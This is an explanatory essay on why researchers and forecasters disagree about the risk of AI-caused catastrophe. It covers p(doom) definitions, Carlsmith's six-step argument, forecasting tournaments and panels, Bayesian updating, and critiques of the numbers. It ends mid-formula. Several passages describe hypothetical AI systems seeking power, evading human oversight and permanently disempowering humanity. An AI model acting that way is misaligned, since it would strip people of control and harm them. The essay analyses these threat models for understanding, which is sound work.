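# Disagreement over catastrophic AI risk: how to weigh it, how to test it, and what follows if either side is right

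## What do the two sides disagree about?

Researchers and forecasters disagree about how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. Some put the chance at 10% or more, and others put it far below 1%. Computer scientists have worried about losing control of intelligent machines since Alan Turing's day, but the disagreement reached much of the public only in September 2026. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reported that Evan Hubinger wrote on X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend.

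Hubinger was supporting a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, saying that neither it nor its rival OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to GDN Online, Hubinger rated the risk from existing models as low and worried about later systems that might improve themselves, but did not explain in the post how these systems would kill everyone.

Many readers took the post for a communications blunder or for fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), the software engineer Jake Gold objected to the number itself, arguing that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no established field has a record of predicting one. The marketing theory explains little on its own, because prominent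 researchers outside Anthropic, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, had given similar figures for years. Gold's objection is harder to dismiss, but readers can't judge it without knowing what the number represents.

### What the words mean

*Transformative AI* is AI whose effect on society, good or bad, would be at least as large as that of the industrial revolution. A *global catastrophe* is an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years, which today would mean over 800 million deaths. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes catastrophic from existential events by whether the survivors could rebuild. It counts the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people, among history's catastrophes, though that toll falls below the 10%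 threshold.

*P(doom)* is the informal name for a person's *credence* (their degree of belief, written as a probability) that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Some people count only literal extinction as doom, as Scribner (2026) explains in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

Scholars define catastrophe more carefully, but they also disagree with each other. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), one of the standard analyses of the risk, was written by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith while he was at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It counts as a catastrophe any event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation. Under that definition, adapted from the philosopher Toby Ord, machines taking permanent control would very probably qualify even if they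 killed nobody. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) distinguishes extinction, near-extinction, a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, and a loss of political control that leaves people free in their private lives. It counts all of these except the last as catastrophes.

So a forecast of one outcome can't be used as a forecast of another. A plague that killed a fifth of humanity, after which the rest recovered, would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one, while a permanent machine takeover that killed no one could be existential without being a global catastrophe. Hubinger's figure is for extinction, the narrowest outcome on the list, so anyone who accepts it must give existential catastrophe at least as high a probability over the same decade. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board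 that same week, worded his view more cautiously. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment, and adds that most people could then die. His credence in those deaths may be much lower than his credence in the loss of control.

Estimates of p(doom) also cover different periods, and they mean little without a date and a definition of doom. Hubinger spoke of ten years, Carlsmith's estimate runs to 2070, and Cappelen and colleagues think in terms of a few thousand years.

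### The chain of claims

The argument for concern has four steps: developers build AI that is much more capable than people, its aims diverge from ours, it can overpower us, and society fails to respond in time. The argument doesn't require a machine that hates people, though newcomers often assume it does. In Carlsmith's account, a system that plans ahead in pursuit of almost any objective has a reason to gain and keep power, because power helps it reach the objective. People who compete with it for resources or try to stop it are then in the way. Carlsmith points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but is not *trying* to spread. A capable system with the wrong objective would be trying to gain power, which is why the concerned side does not treat the danger as one more kind of industrial accident.

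Carlsmith splits the chain into six claims about the years up to 2070 and estimates the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones are true. The right-hand column shows the running product of these probabilities.

| Claim | Credence, given the rows above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands power, and beats the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion | 65% | 65% |
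| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

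The result is about 5%. Carlsmith published it in 2021 and a year later raised the overall estimate to above 10%. Carlsmith insists that the individual entries are rough, but they are useful for finding where two people disagree. Someone might accept five of the rows but believe that safe systems will be about as easy to build as dangerous ones, and so put the third row at 5% instead of Carlsmith's 40%. That change lowers the total to 0.6%. This person would usually be called a sceptic, despite agreeing with Carlsmith on every other row.

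AI could also cause a catastrophe without following this chain. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a "decisive" route, an open takeover by something like an uncontrollable superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller AI-induced harms weaken economic and political structures until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Rejecting the takeover story does not rule out the accumulative route, which Carlsmith's product of probabilities leaves out.

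### Several kinds of sceptic

Rejecting any one step in the argument for catastrophic risk is enough to make someone a sceptic, so the term covers people who disagree with each other. Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways humanity might survive. In a *technical plateau*, the science proves too hard and extremely powerful AI never arrives. In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans it. Under *alignment*, such AI arrives, but its goals keep it from destroying us. Under *oversight*, some systems have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

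*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the arguments that guests on the Lex Fridman podcast made about AI, and found that the two sides disagreed mostly about forecasts and mechanisms, and seldom about values. Ten of the optimistic speakers argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Others argued that AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous, because it is designed rather than evolved. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects capable AI but thinks defences will keep up with it. He expects personal AI assistants to filter out manipulation, and breakthroughs to spread through the industry too fast for anyone to hold a decisive lead. Someone who expects slow progress and someone who expects adequate safeguards can both put the chance of catastrophe at 0.5%, and each may think the other's reason is wrong.

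Cappelen and colleagues identify a weak point in each survival story. They argue that the money and talent now going into AI make a technical plateau less likely, and that a ban is hard to achieve because developers are racing one another and none wants to stop alone. Alignment has to overcome competition for resources between people and machines, and oversight has to become more reliable as the systems become more powerful. They grant that some of the technical objections, such as a shortage of human data to train on, apply more to the next few decades than to the next few millennia. This matters for Hubinger's claim, which is about one decade, because slow progress is a much stronger objection to a ten-year forecast than to a thousand-year one. However, as Axios observed, AI's leaps in autonomy and in speeding up AI research over the previous year have made that objection harder to defend.

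Differences at each step also multiply. If each of the four layers of protection has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. An optimist who gives each layer a 90% chance of working arrives at one in ten thousand, and a pessimist who gives each 10% arrives at about 66%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an exercise in which a concerned group put the chance of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and a sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Four layers produce about the first figure if each has a 67% chance of failing, and about the second if each has a 19% chance. The groups may not have reasoned this way, but the arithmetic shows how disagreement about each layer could produce a gap this large.

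Cappelen and colleagues conclude that a very low p(doom) requires too much confidence. They calculate that someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must still be 75% sure of alignment or oversight to get the risk down to 5%. The calculation is right, but a sceptic does not have to be confident at every layer. Being 99.9% sure that any single layer will hold limits the total risk to 0.1%, however likely the others are to fail. The disagreement is then over whether anyone can justify that much certainty about one layer.

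### When, how likely, and what to do

People in this debate often conflate three questions: when transformative AI will arrive, how likely it is to do severe harm, and what precautions are worth taking. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its expert panel about the first two separately. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers dates and social impact, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population.

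A forecast that AI will kill everyone by a given date combines the chance that superhuman AI arrives by then with the chance that, if it does, it kills everyone by then. Suppose one person puts these chances at 25% and 48% over the next ten years, and another puts them at 80% and 15%. Both forecasts come to 12%, and both people could have signed Hubinger's post. But if a breakthrough made superhuman AI certain within the decade, the first person's forecast would rise to 48% and the second's only to 15%.

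What to do about the risk is, in Carlsmith's words, "a further question" from how likely it is. Some experts think loss of control is unlikely but deserves attention because it would be so severe, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, even though the group was divided over whether AI is a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. Conversely, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had all given p(doom) estimates of roughly 10–25% while their companies continued development, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). Some critics object mainly to where attention goes. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie argue in *The Illusion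 Of AI's Existential Risk* that talk of extinction may keep society from dealing with the harm AI does now.

### Odds, evidence and scores

Credences are easier to compare as *odds*, the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't. A credence of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 10% is 1 to 9.

A starting credence usually comes from a *reference class*, a set of past cases that resemble the new one, and it depends heavily on which class is chosen. If the class is new technologies, the starting figure is tiny, because none has ever wiped out humanity. The figure is higher if the class is encounters between a species and a more intelligent one, and those concerned about AI often point out that the fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans. Carlsmith finds this comparison suggestive but far from conclusive, since chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas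 people will shape the AI they build. Another class Carlsmith mentions, detailed visions of how the future will go, favours the sceptics because such visions are generally wrong.

*Bayes' rule* tells a person how far to move from the starting point when evidence comes in:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Suppose someone trusts two forecasters, Ada and Ben, equally. Ada gives an event a 20% chance, Ben gives it 2%, and it happens. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the odds that Ada is right rather than Ben rise from 1:1 to 10:1, a probability of about 91%. Someone who had trusted Ben five times as much as Ada would finish at 2:1 for Ada.

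If the event had not happened, the odds would have shifted far less, to only about 1.2 to 1 in Ben's favor, because Ada gave that outcome 80% and Ben gave it 98%. Twelve separate events of this sort would have to fail to occur before the odds passed 10 to 1.

Two people can also apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same evidence and still disagree, because they started with different odds. If one starts at odds of 1 to 999 that AI is dangerous and the other at 1 to 9, and both then see evidence five times as probable if AI is dangerous as if it is safe, they end at probabilities of about 0.5% and 36%.

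A *scoring rule* is a formula for grading a probability forecast against the outcome. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, Ada's forecast of 0.20 scores (1 − 0.20)² = 0.64 and Ben's forecast of 0.02 scores (1 − 0.02)² = 0.96; if it doesn't, Ada scores 0.04 and Ben scores 0.0004.

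## How large is the gap, and what are the estimates worth?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute compared the two sides' estimates in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Of the 169 participants, 80 were *superforecasters*, generalists with a proven record of accuracy, mostly on questions that resolve within a few years. The other 89 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. From June to October they wrote out their reasons, argued in teams and revised their forecasts.

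The median superforecaster gave a 2.1% chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median AI expert gave 12% and 3%, according to dig.watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* Extinction here meant a fall to 5,000 people or fewer, according to *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023).

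On these medians, the experts thought catastrophe about six times as likely as the superforecasters did, and extinction about eight times as likely. These gaps are far narrower than the one between 20% and 0.12% in the adversarial collaboration, but the Forecasting Research Institute ran that exercise with only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the deadline set for the forecast.

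| AI-caused extinction by | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The ratio is smaller for later dates, which suggests that much of the disagreement in 2022 was about how soon powerful AI would arrive. When superforecasters were told to assume that it would arrive by 2070, their estimate for 2100 more than quadrupled, to about 1%. The 2030 row deserves the least weight, because few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between one in a million and one in 5,000.

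Estimates varied more within each group than between the two medians, so knowing someone's group would have told you rather little about their estimate. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, a 48-fold spread, as the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. At least a quarter of the AI experts therefore gave a lower probability than the median superforecaster. The superforecasters' individual answers covered about eleven orders of magnitude.

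Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the tournament is best read as a record of what informed people thought before most of them had used a capable chatbot.

### The figures for 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Forecasting Research Institute's current source of expert forecasts, known as LEAP. The panel began with 339 people from industry, academia and policy, who answer new questions each month. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Institute asked how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe (the death of more than 10% of humanity), both overall and in two imagined scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

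Since September 2026 the Institute has also collected forecasts from AI models through its Automated AI Risk Outlook. Every week several leading models search the web and submit probabilities with a short rationale, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The last row of the table gives the median forecast of four models on 10 September, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

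| Chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median LEAP expert | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Same, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Same, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Median of four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe, whether by 2050 or by 2100, five times as high if progress is rapid as if it is slow. But even if progress is rapid, with AI at or above the best human level by 2030, the median expert gives only a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2050. Evan Hubinger puts the chance of outright extinction within a decade above 10%. A faster timetable can't account for that difference, so most of it must come from what each of them expects very capable AI to do.

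LEAP's 5% for 2100 is lower than the 12% from AI experts in 2022, but the two groups are too different for this to show that experts have become less worried. LEAP recruited more widely than the 2022 tournament, where about 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that treats AI risk as one of the world's main problems, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

The Institute's summary of the ninth wave reports no superforecaster median for the 10%-of-humanity question, but it reports one for a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Here the usual order of the groups is reversed. The median superforecaster gave 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. So people who think catastrophe is very unlikely generally do not expect AI to be harmless. Some forecasters wrote that they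 expected serious accidents to lead to protective rules long before the death toll could reach 10% of humanity.

AIRO's medians are higher than the experts', except for the estimates for 2030, which are both below 0.5%. For 2050, individual models ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of the four models is the average of the middle two, which must be about 6%. Since neither of those two exceeded 7.5%, neither can be below 4.5%, which makes Opus 5 the outlier. The columnist Harford (2026) gives the dashboard's 2050 figure as under 5% in *The problem with P(doom)*. A change of about a percentage point between readings probably doesn't reflect new information about the world.

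The blogger Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. He adds that they did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that both human and AI forecasters keep underestimating AI progress. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year, and it has since solved one. If faster progress means more risk, as LEAP's experts believe, underestimating progress would make AIRO's figures too low. The models' estimates are also not fully independent of the human ones, since a model that searches the web for evidence about AI catastrophe will find the human estimates there.

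### A lower bar for catastrophe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham, Noetel and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher estimates than LEAP's 0.3% for 2030. Between September and November 2025, the team, based partly at MIT, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts answered in three rounds and could revise their ratings after seeing the others' anonymous answers and reasons (the Delphi method). They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments carried on as they were. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design. That is about 70 times LEAP's figure for any AI catastrophe.

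Most of the difference probably comes from how the studies define "catastrophic". The Delphi study's definition covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or similarly large harm to things like democracy and privacy. LEAP's definition requires over 800 million deaths. A very bad computer worm could meet the Delphi definition through financial losses alone, without killing anyone.

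LEAP's question about smaller events provides a rough check because it also uses a threshold of $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16%, which is inside the Delphi panel's range. This is only approximate, because medians don't strictly multiply and LEAP's alternative threshold of 50 deaths is far lower than a million. Still, the two groups appear 70-fold apart on "catastrophe" but give similar estimates when the thresholds are similar.

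The answer format may also have raised the Delphi figures. Each expert distributed 100 points over five categories, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone with no idea who spread the points evenly would have put 20 on catastrophe. We don't know that the experts did this, but the possibility is a reason not to read much into a figure of about 20%. The team also reported means, which a few very worried respondents can pull up. And each expert rated only the risks in their own field, where they may be most alarmed.

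Saeri and colleagues make many of these points themselves. They describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and warn against combining the 18 risks into a single probability of at least one catastrophe, because the same disaster could count under several risks. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year.

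### How the wording moves the number

Besides the definition, how a question is asked can change the answer by more than the whole gap between experts and superforecasters. The tournament's organisers also surveyed the public about the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. When they asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they asked for odds and showed examples of very unlikely events, the median fell below one in ten million. Because they made both changes at once, we can't tell how much each contributed to the drop. But a person whose answer shifted that much between the two questions wouldn't have a settled belief that either survey could measure.

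Professional forecasters are presumably steadier than that, but they can still anchor on numbers they have just read. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, and four of them were exactly 5%. The others were 10%, 0.05% and a range from 0 to 10%. The AI experts' median for extinction was 3%. But the superforecasters had the same list and settled on 0.38%, so anchoring could explain the gap only if they were better at resisting it, which is possible but unproven.

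Even a careful survey organisation can misreport what it asked. A LEAP report described one of its results as the probability that experts gave to "rapid" AI progress. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the panel had actually estimated what percentage of LEAP's members would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the description of what had happened. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance of rapid progress, and that everyone will recognise it if it comes. Your best guess for the share of panellists who will say "rapid" is then close to zero, not 30%, because progress will most likely not be rapid, in which case hardly anyone will say it was.

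The choice of average matters because opinions are so widely spread. Suppose five forecasters answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 40%. Their median is 1% and their mean is about 9%, and a headline writer could accurately report either. The median and mean differ even among people who largely agree that the risk is high. In February 2026, 59 people connected with a summit on existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%.

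### The argument that the numbers are too unreliable to use

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should disregard all of these figures. Unlike some critics, they mostly accept that you can put a probability on something that has never happened, and they don't object to extinction forecasts as an academic activity. Narayanan even co-authored the LEAP report, which fits the essay's view that forecasts of AI's progress and economic effects can be useful. But a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, and the two argue that a forecaster can justify a number to a sceptic in only three ways: from past cases, from a trusted theory, or by asking for trust in the forecaster's own judgement. They try to show that each fails for extinction by AI.

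An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, and choosing different records might change the estimate by 20%. For human extinction from AI, people have offered animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the forecast depends on whether anyone can build superintelligent AI and whether they would lose control of it, and that none of these comparisons helps answer either question.

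In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff tried to work out what such comparisons would imply if taken seriously. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI with superhuman ability in all domains. The table shows five of the classes, with the weighted average and the highest figure within each.

| Reference class | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Species wiped out after a far more intelligent species appears | 6.7% | 67% |
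| Inventions that seemed to threaten extinction | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| Products with a serious defect, such as recalled cars and drugs | 2.3% | 58.5% |
| Incidents with existing AI systems, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0.07% | 0.1% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and supernovae | 0.005% | 0.06% |

The classes give a chance of extinction by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on how one combines them. They give a higher chance, from 5% to 60%, that AI will control resources that people now hold. Each class is meant to resemble the arrival of superhuman AI, so anyone who doubts that superhuman AI will arrive by 2070 should scale the figures down.

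The row for inventions shows how much judgement goes into even a simple count. No invention has yet caused human extinction, and a plain tally would make the risk zero. Freitas-Groff instead starts from a standard assumption about unknown rates, the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which works as though half an extinction had already occurred in one extra trial. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimate for the next one is

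0.5 / (*n* + 1)

The estimate is 6.3% if you count seven inventions as having looked threatening, and 0.6% if you count eighty. The historical record doesn't show which list is right. The half in the numerator of both estimates comes from the prior, not from any observation.

An obvious complaint is that comparing AI with past cases becomes what Freitas-Groff calls "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps citing the comparison it prefers. He answers that the exercise still shows which comparison a person has to rely on to reach a given number. High figures, for example, rely on what humans did to other animals. I think he describes the exercise's value fairly, but that value is modest. The top of the range is over 1,600 times the bottom, so the range can't settle whether to restrict AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that it can't be used like an insurer's table. But the claim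 that we can learn nothing from past cases is too strong. Someone who says one in a billion, or 90%, is well outside the range and needs a specific reason for that estimate.

Defenders of forecasting add that people routinely make useful forecasts without a clear reference class. In December 2021 the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The combined forecast stood at 34% by 15 December, 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February, while some commentators were still explaining why there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example shows that a number can sum up scattered evidence better than many articles can. It gives weaker support to forecasts of extinction, because states have invaded their neighbours many times and the forecasters had troop movements to watch.

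**A trusted theory.** Scientists can estimate the risk of a global catastrophe from an asteroid even though nobody has seen one happen. They have counted thousands of small impacts, which lets them work out how rare large ones are, and they use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. AI risk, by contrast, depends on technical progress and how governments respond, and nobody has equations for either. Narayanan and Kapoor note that when the tournament's participants explained their figures, they mostly speculated about how AI might or might not come to kill people.

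The critics' point is hard to dispute, since only the multiplication in Carlsmith's six-step estimate is deductive and the entries are judgements. Its defenders can reply that the number was never supposed to work like an asteroid forecast. Ezra Karger, who helped to run the tournament, makes this case in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. In his view, policy debates already assume that these risks are big enough to matter, without anyone saying how big. Published figures, even if they are wrong, let a critic say whether the experts are too worried or not worried enough, and why. They also let two people who put the risk at one in a million and at 10% say in advance how a given event, such as an AI-enabled attack that shuts down a national power grid, would change each of their estimates.

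**The forecaster's own judgement.** What remains, Narayanan and Kapoor say, are "feelings dressed up as numbers". Two critics repeated the point in September 2026, after Hubinger's post. Gold contrasts AI with Covid, where epidemiologists had earlier outbreaks to compare and tested biological mechanisms to reason from. Most people who hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job title will assume that something similar lies behind it. Gold accepts that such numbers can help technical people compare their beliefs, and wants researchers to warn the public in words. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that pooling many baseless numbers produces a single baseless number. (Shendruk's article also moves Hubinger's deadline up to 2030, when the post said "within the next decade", which would make it a much more alarming claim.)

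Both are right about how the public hears these figures. Shendruk's point about pooling depends on people's errors pointing in different directions, so that averaging cancels them. Averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone shares, and shared errors are a serious possibility in this field because everyone reads the same few estimates.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a good record on other questions would not show whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. One forecaster always states the true probability of every event. Another does the same but never goes below 1%, and so exaggerates every one-in-a-million risk. Under the Brier score, it would take about a trillion forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the first is better, because only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1% and the penalty for exaggerating on those is tiny. If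 the floor is ε, the average difference in score is about ε³, or one in a million here, and it can't be distinguished from noise until the number of questions approaches 1/ε⁶. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, which grades a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, it would take about a hundred million.

The calculation is sound, but it assumes a test that includes every kind of question. A test of only rare events would be much shorter. If a forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and none of them happens, either the forecaster exaggerates or an outcome with only a 5% chance occurred (0.99^300). Such a test can therefore catch habitual exaggeration of small risks. But there are no past AI extinctions to test a forecaster on, so the problem of the missing reference class remains. Whether skill on ordinary questions carries over is a separate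 question that depends on the forecasters' actual record.

### A low number, a wide range, or no number?

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the estimates are very unreliable, it doesn't follow that the risk is small. Their essay comes close to drawing that conclusion. It lists several reasons why forecasts might be too high: people become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world; a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment in parts of the safety community; and some scoring rules set no limit on the penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, which makes it prudent to report the upper end of one's range. Narayanan and Kapoor mention in a footnote that there are also reasons why forecasts might be too low, but they find those less persuasive and leave them aside because, they argue, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict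 people's freedom.

That may be a good rule for governments, but it assigns the burden of proof and isn't evidence about AI. Similarly, a court that acquits for lack of evidence hasn't shown that the defendant is innocent. One reader made the same objection under the essay, arguing that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

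Doubt about your own reasoning also tends to raise very small estimates. Suppose your best model of AI puts the chance of extinction at one in a million, but you think there's a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case the risk would be 1%. Your overall estimate is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times what the model gives, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the model is wrong. The same doubt lowers very high estimates, since someone whose argument yields 95% should also allow for having made a mistake.

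One good argument for starting with a low probability is that a claim with no evidence behind it deserves very little credence. If a stranger predicts, without giving reasons, that aliens will land within ten years, nobody responds by choosing a middling probability. This argument applies to AI catastrophe only to the extent that the reasons for expecting it are as weak as the reasons for expecting aliens. The AI case has at least some support, because companies are openly trying to build AI that surpasses people, though this doesn't show that the result would be lethal. Deciding how low to start therefore requires assessing the argument for the risk, not just pointing out that the forecasts are unreliable.

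A wide range is the more honest response, but its average can be much higher than its middle. If someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%, the middle of their range is between 0.1% and 1%. But if they have to act on a single probability, they should use the average, which is 2.8%, and nine-tenths of that comes from the 10% possibility. If they cut the weight on that possibility from 25% to 5% and share the rest equally among the others, the average falls to about 0.9%. Wide uncertainty therefore doesn't average out to a negligible risk, but the average is only as reliable as the weight on the top of the range, which people have the least evidence about.

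Using words instead of numbers has its own problems, because people disagree widely about what "very unlikely" means. People can also interpret the same number differently. Narayanan and Kapoor report that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described a p(doom) of 15% as techno-optimism, and they comment that this is about a thousand times what they would call optimistic. That puts their own limit near 0.015%. They also recommend policies that would help on balance even if the risk is negligible, an approach that needs no estimate as long as such policies are enough. But a government that rejects a costly restriction because the odds are unknown has still acted as though they were too low to justify the cost.

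For many decisions, the probability is the less useful half of a forecast. Harford retells a story about planners at a large maker of mainframe computers who carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Their figures may well have been accurate, but they gave little thought to whether customers would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles, which was the question that mattered to the company.

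## Why has long debate not closed the gap?

Neither side persuaded the other much in the 2022 tournament, though the organisers rewarded participants for sharing persuasive arguments. Some readers blamed the format, including the blogger Scott Alexander. He suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and had too little time to absorb them in two months of discussion that also covered a dozen other questions. So in April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again, with fewer people and a single main question. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full account, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

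The project was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change each side's mind. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasons well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. The two groups argued on a private forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

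The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. The other side's arguments had little to do with even these changes. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Only one cited something close to the sceptics' case, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

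Small shifts are common when opponents collaborate. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of such collaborators, about 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. But some of those scholars had run new studies together, whereas the AI participants had only each other's arguments to consider.

### Did they understand each other?

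Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap: the two sides had not understood each other, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things in the longer run, or they disagreed about matters that go well beyond AI.

To check the first, they asked everyone at the end to name the three best arguments on each side. For the sceptical side, the concerned participants wrote that extinction would require many unprecedented things to go wrong, that killing everybody is very hard, and that the case for the risk is mostly theoretical. The sceptics' own list was much the same. The sceptics also correctly named the concerned side's arguments: rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment and the pressure on developers to be incautious.

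Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence against misunderstanding in their summary and "strong" evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems more accurate, because people can list an argument without grasping why anyone finds it convincing, and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood their arguments. Still, the results make it hard to attribute the gap to sceptics never having heard the case.

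### What would change their minds

If the two sides disagreed mainly about what would happen in the next few years, they should agree once everyone assumes that a particular event has happened. Researchers and participants therefore looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change a person's credence in the main claim. They came up with about 250 ideas. Participants then spent about ten minutes each on 33 of the most promising and about an hour each on four.

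They gave the chance that the event would happen and their credence in catastrophe if it did. The researchers calculated the credence if it did not, because the two must average back to what the person believes now:

credence now = chance of event × credence if it happens + chance of no event × credence if it doesn't

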